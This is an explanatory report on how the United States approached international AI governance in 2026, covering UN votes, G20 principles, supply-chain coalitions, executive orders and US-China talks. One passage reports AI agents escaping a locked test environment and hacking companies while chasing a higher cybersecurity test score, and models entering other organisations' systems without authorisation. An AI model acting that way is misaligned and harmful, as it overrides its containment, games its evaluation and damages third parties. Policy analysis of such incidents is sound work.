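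Refusing to sign a plan like this has far more effect than voting against a resolution. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. If neither country joined, an inspectorate with authority only over its members would have no authority over about 90% of that computing power. Other governments could still set conditions for American models sold in their markets, as the EU does through its AI Act, but they would have much less access to a model that a US company trains and uses only in the United States.

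### The Russian resolution of November 2026

In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI that Russia had introduced. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the newspaper Коммерсантъ. The UN counted 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave the same figures for and against but 42 abstentions.

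The draft supported the scientific panel and the dialogue, and affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. It also stressed technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and closing the gap between rich and poor countries, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (2026) in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*. It left out military AI. Neither account mentions a limit on models or a duty for developers, and the resolution would only be a recommendation anyway.

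EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, reports the American objection but not the US vote, which was almost certainly a no. The US delegation said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It probably meant open-source AI, because Chumakov said that some countries had complained of too much attention to it and that Russia had removed the most contested passages. The Trump administration seems to have objected to the UN expressing a preference, not to open models themselves, which its Action Plan encouraged American developers to release.

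Many of the 57 countries that voted no objected to the text and timing of Russia's draft, so their votes should not be counted as support for the American position on global rules. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Norway voted no two months after it helped lead the call for mandatory testing. Mills calls the vote the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded, which may be true by the numbers.

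The 79 supporters also wanted different things. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in setting the rules. It had good reason, since a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had no part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Zambia, however, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue.

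The American vote is also part of a wider pattern. At the same meeting, the United States was one of three countries to oppose a resolution on trade and development, which 134 supported. It argued that the Assembly was the wrong place for the discussion. The full Assembly is due to consider the AI draft in December. The result is unlikely to change much, because every UN member already has a seat on the committee.

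### The American aim at the G20, and what ministers agreed

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, which lets it choose the topics and prepare the first drafts. On 1 September, as ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the administration announced that it wanted members to agree not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The next day, the ministers issued a joint statement and a separate set of principles. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the outcome "a historic moment of unity".

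Neither text contains the promise about new bodies. The closest passage in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* is a request that each government make its own policy and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". The same sentence also allows for "engagement in international discussions". A government could follow it fully while attending the UN dialogue, and even while supporting a new oversight body that it considered compatible with national sovereignty.

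The Carolina Principles never mention AI by name, but they contain much else that the administration wanted. Ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address. When they weigh a rule, they are to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", meaning what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. International cooperation is to be voluntary. Vance made a similar case in Paris, in much stronger language.

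Yet the principles do not require the EU to weaken its AI Act. They are non-binding, and each list in them begins with "We aim to". The ministers also recognise each member's own legal framework and ask for the principles to be applied flexibly, and the EU can argue that its Act addresses the kind of gap that justifies new regulation.

The accompanying G20 ministerial statement keeps older G20 language. Ministers refer repeatedly to "trustworthy" AI, call for "human-centric" innovation and acknowledge the G20 AI Principles, adopted in 2019, which cover transparency, safety and accountability. They do so again in the G20 AI Prosperity Objectives, a companion text on skills, where they also acknowledge the importance of international cooperation. The ministers also say, in language that sounds much more like that of the host, the United States, that "consumers will determine which AI models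 best meet their needs" through free competition.

The published texts do not show which government asked for which phrase. Other members presumably defended the earlier commitments, but the United States gave up little by keeping them, since Trump's first administration had endorsed the 2019 principles. The United States also accepted the word "trustworthy" to describe AI. The same word appeared in the Paris declaration it refused to sign, so its objection to that declaration cannot have been only to the vocabulary of safety.

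Because decisions required consensus, the United States could block wording that favoured global oversight but could not get the other members to rule such oversight out. G20 leaders could still return to the question when they meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

### Pax Silica, a coalition built on supply chains

The administration has had more freedom to act in groups it convenes itself. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, metals needed for many electronic components. Members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten members, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

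At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which Tanner and colleagues summarise as agreement on a "pro-growth approach to AI". More governments signed it than have joined Pax Silica, which requires more of its members.

Unlike most declarations, Pax Silica comes with practical benefits. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The money is meant to fund a digital platform that verifies where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds their shipment. The platform would connect to systems that customs authorities, ports and shippers already use. A pilot would begin with Panama's ports and customs authorities, and other members could join if it works. Countries that stay outside might then face slower trade in goods they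 badly need, which would give them a stronger reason to join than agreement on a text.

This follows the Action Plan's reasoning that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. But supply chains give Washington limited control over what its partners do elsewhere. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June, and less than two weeks later its UN ambassador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue that the United States had called an overreach. The EU also joined Pax Silica but kept its own binding rules.

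### Agreements made without Washington

China is going further than issuing declarations by setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in that city.

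US opposition at the UN could not prevent the organisation's founding, because the founders needed neither a General Assembly resolution nor American consent. That opposition may have helped China, which can now present itself as the large AI power that is willing to cooperate. So far, Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which would have far less power than a regulator that could inspect laboratories or stop a model's release.

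The US government also did not sign the Paris Call of November 2026, a declaration on AI safety and security. Like the declaration that Vance's delegation had declined to sign in Paris 21 months earlier, it was not legally binding.

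## The reasons for the US position, the objections, and the controls Washington uses itself

By December 2026 the United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration, voted against the UN's scientific panel and stayed out of the Paris Call. Some of its officials' objections, such as that regulation would slow growth, apply to any regulation of AI. Others apply only to letting foreign governments help regulate it. The two kinds of objection should be assessed separately because the Trump administration has itself imposed binding controls on AI models, which is much harder to reconcile with a general opposition to regulation than with opposition to foreign control.

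### Growth and the lead over China

Trump's main reason is economic. In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) quotes him as refusing to "stifle growth" of something "bigger than the industrial revolution". He also worries about losing the US lead over China. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on frontier models because, Newsday reported, he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead".

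If a few months' lead matters, a developer that waits for official approval loses some of its lead and revenue that could pay for the next model, while a Chinese rival that does not wait catches up. The EU's experience gives this view some support. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, so even a government committed to binding rules found its own timetable too demanding.

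But the argument is much stronger against rules that bind only American companies than against rules that bind Chinese companies too. If both countries accept the same delay, neither has to fall behind the other. China might sign and then cheat, which is a serious worry, but it concerns verification and has little to do with growth. There is also little evidence of how large the cost would be. A month of government testing before release would delay sales, but the company could keep training its next model in the meantime.

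### Who gains from regulation

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November 2026 proposals for AI legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Vance had made a similar point in Paris. The cost of lawyers, evaluators and audits is easier to bear for a large company with billions of dollars in revenue than for a start-up.

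Legislators can answer much of this by setting a high threshold, as Biden did for his reporting requirement, so that only the largest developers have to comply. Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic's own training. However, some start-ups hope to become frontier developers, and rules with a high threshold would still hinder them.

Companies can also shape light rules to serve their own interests. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump's change of mind in May reportedly followed calls from Sacks and technology executives. The revised order Trump signed in June shortened the government review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Self-interest is therefore a reason to scrutinize companies' requests for more or less regulation, but it doesn't show which rule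 is better. No federal licensing law is in force, so nobody can yet measure how one would affect competition.

### Rivals and voters

The administration has some grounds for fearing that international bodies give rivals influence over American technology. Russia's resolution at the UN is one example. Tanner and colleagues describe another from July 2026, when a Chinese research academy used a UN telecoms agency's summit in Geneva to invite organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Such efforts matter because whoever writes the tests has some say over which models pass.

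Staying out of international rule-making leaves China to write more of the rules, and the administration had told diplomats in its own Action Plan to argue for American approaches. The risk to the United States also depends on how an international body makes decisions. The United States can veto any binding measure in the Security Council, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The US argument is strongest against a body that could bind the country by majority vote, and no such body exists for AI.

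Democratic control is a better argument against a global regulator. American voters can vote out the president and members of Congress who write a bad rule, but they cannot remove an international inspectorate. Two-thirds of the Senate must first approve a treaty, and the United States can withdraw from one, though doing so usually strains relations with other countries. Voters would find it harder to check an agency that could write new rules after ratification.

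This argument is about who should decide, and American voters might well choose stricter rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, cite a poll by their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

### Whether the warnings are credible

Trump told the General Assembly that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". Roytburg reports that he had called the existential threat a "hoax" earlier that month. There is a reasonable case for doubting the threat. Nobody has observed an AI system causing a catastrophe on that scale, so forecasts of one rest on argument and on extrapolation from smaller events. Some of the forecasters also sell AI. But the comparison with global warming is poor, because the planet has warmed much as scientists predicted.

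Smaller events have already happened. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

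These incidents show that leading developers have failed to contain their own models, which is one of the steps in the more alarming forecasts, though they do not show that AI will kill everyone. Trump's own party acknowledges some of the danger. In a summary of the June order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find unknown software flaws and carry out complex cyberattacks with little human help.

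### What American critics want

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or a global regulator.

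OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. It hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", according to a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The aim is international but leaves Washington in charge, so it is closer to the administration's position than it appeared from the headlines.

The case for preparing early is that governments are slow. In June, Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. Sceptics of regulation can also cite this slowness, since legislatures may write rules for models that are already out of date.

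In September, France organised a UN Security Council session on the malicious use of AI and the loss of control over advanced models, scheduled for the day after Trump's speech. Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Hugging Face's chief executive and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, were due to speak. Roytburg expected Altman and Amodei to ask for "close to the opposite" of what Trump wanted. OpenAI described Altman's speech more mildly, saying he would discuss the company's safety work and the importance of international cooperation, which need not involve binding rules.

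Amodei's most detailed proposals concern domestic law. On 12 September he asked companies to slow down voluntarily, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted the government to be able to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

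Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that his ideas have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In Congress the picture is more mixed. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside companies, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.
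- Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need a licence to release an advanced model.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would verify developers' work, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.

All three are domestic, so a member of Congress could vote for any of them and still oppose a treaty. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the threat of a veto as an opening for lighter legislation that deals with the main concerns.

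### The administration's alternative

Trump and his allies, who insist that AI should accelerate without ground rules from governments, have more support than *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) suggests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Amodei's fears overblown. The AI Daily Brief reports that days before the employees' letter, most large technology companies had signed a separate letter asking the administration to protect open-source AI. The administration also does not oppose all legislation. In March 2026 Trump proposed a national framework covering child protection, free speech and the workforce, among other subjects, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

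Washington prefers self-regulation for frontier safety. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check those controls and an outside auditor assess them, and to give oversight to an independent board committee. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, and Amodei called the accord "a start".

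In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It told companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These promises are still voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

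The accord improves on Biden's 2023 commitments in two ways. An outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, and the FTC would have a fairly clear deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have done so. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), defends self-regulation in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, but thinks it needs government involvement. The accord's signatories also left open the possibility of making its measures law.

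### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump had already given the government a role in examining new models by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order sets up a process for frontier models.

First, officials develop a classified way to measure how capable models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models". The designation is not based on biological weapons or loss of human control, both of which counted under Biden's order.

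A developer can then ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This is earlier than the 30 days before public release that news reports often describe. The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together, so that hospitals, banks and utilities, for example, have time to strengthen their defences.

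Every step is voluntary for the developer. Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials had 60 days to design the framework, a deadline that Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) puts at 1 August.

AFP (2026) reported that Google and Anthropic welcomed the order, but lawyers were more guarded. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery it creates. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* advises developers that taking part may become an industry norm.

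CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation body, has separate voluntary agreements with developers to test models' capabilities and security before public release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Yet Trump's June order gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and only a consultative role to CAISI's parent body. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. A developer might therefore give the same model to two parts of the government for overlapping purposes.

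### Two withdrawn models and the charge of licensing

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls are legally binding limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order and such interventions together as licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

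They have a good deal of evidence. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September Trump wrote that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, naming Amodei. He also told agencies in a memorandum of 5 June to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. These actions give AI companies strong reasons to accept a "voluntary" review.

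But a licensing system normally requires a developer to get permission before acting, and no federal rule requires that. Commerce acted seven weeks before the June framework was due, so Anthropic's withdrawal cannot have been a penalty under it. The disclaimer also covers only Section 3. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports, so Commerce's action did not contradict the order.

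"Discretionary veto" is a more accurate description than "licensing". The government can stop some models, but developers do not have to ask first. Biden's 2023 order did nearly the reverse, imposing a duty to report but creating no veto. A discretionary veto can be worse for a company than a licence, because licensing usually comes with published criteria and a deadline for the decision. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

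This undermines the claim that binding controls on AI are inherently too burdensome, since Washington has accepted that burden when it thought security required it. Rejecting international rules is still consistent with this, because American officials acted alone under American law, which is what the administration means by sovereignty. Foreign customers may see it differently, since a decision in Washington can affect the services they build on American models and they have no vote on it. In a Brookings article, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), Cameron Kerry argues that the action damaged the administration's own hopes of selling American AI abroad.

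### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump has been more open to cooperation with China than his UN speech suggests. He and President Xi Jinping met in China in May 2026, but their governments established a formal dialogue on AI only after Xi's visit to Washington that September. They agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

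The agreement between the US and China has few specifics. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. Neither country announced inspections, penalties or limits on training. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although some experts valued the new working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

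In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to build the warning channel and exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Still, common testing standards would be a useful first step, because two governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities if they measure those capabilities differently.

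### Biological weapons, and an agreement between a few states

Trump has also offered to help enforce an existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2025, he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an enforcement effort by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created one.

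Trump did not explain how the system would work. AI might compare trade records, scientific papers and satellite images with what governments declare, and identify facilities for closer inspection. But the same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so human inspectors would probably still have to settle the difficult cases. Other countries would also need a way to check the AI, especially if an American company had trained it. The proposal would use AI for verification rather than put AI itself under control, but it does show that Trump's objection to global control of AI does not extend to every binding international rule or every role for the UN.

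A verified agreement on frontier AI between the United States, China and perhaps a few others would not require a global regulator. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1987, a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that let each side inspect the other's sites. Both countries had to consent, no third country could outvote them, and either could leave, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Most of the administration's arguments about rivals, voters and the race with China are weaker against an agreement of this kind.

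Verification would be harder than it was for missiles. Large data centres are difficult to hide, and the United States and China hold most of the relevant computing power. But an inspector cannot tell from outside a data centre what its machines are training, and the owner could run a finished model elsewhere. Chips are also difficult to track. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Huang about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

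Neither government has shown much interest in trying. Roytburg reports that both declined to support the European-led call for binding safety measures in September. Trump would also have to accept that advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify inspections of American data centres. He has little reason to admit Chinese inspectors while he calls the gravest warnings a hoax.
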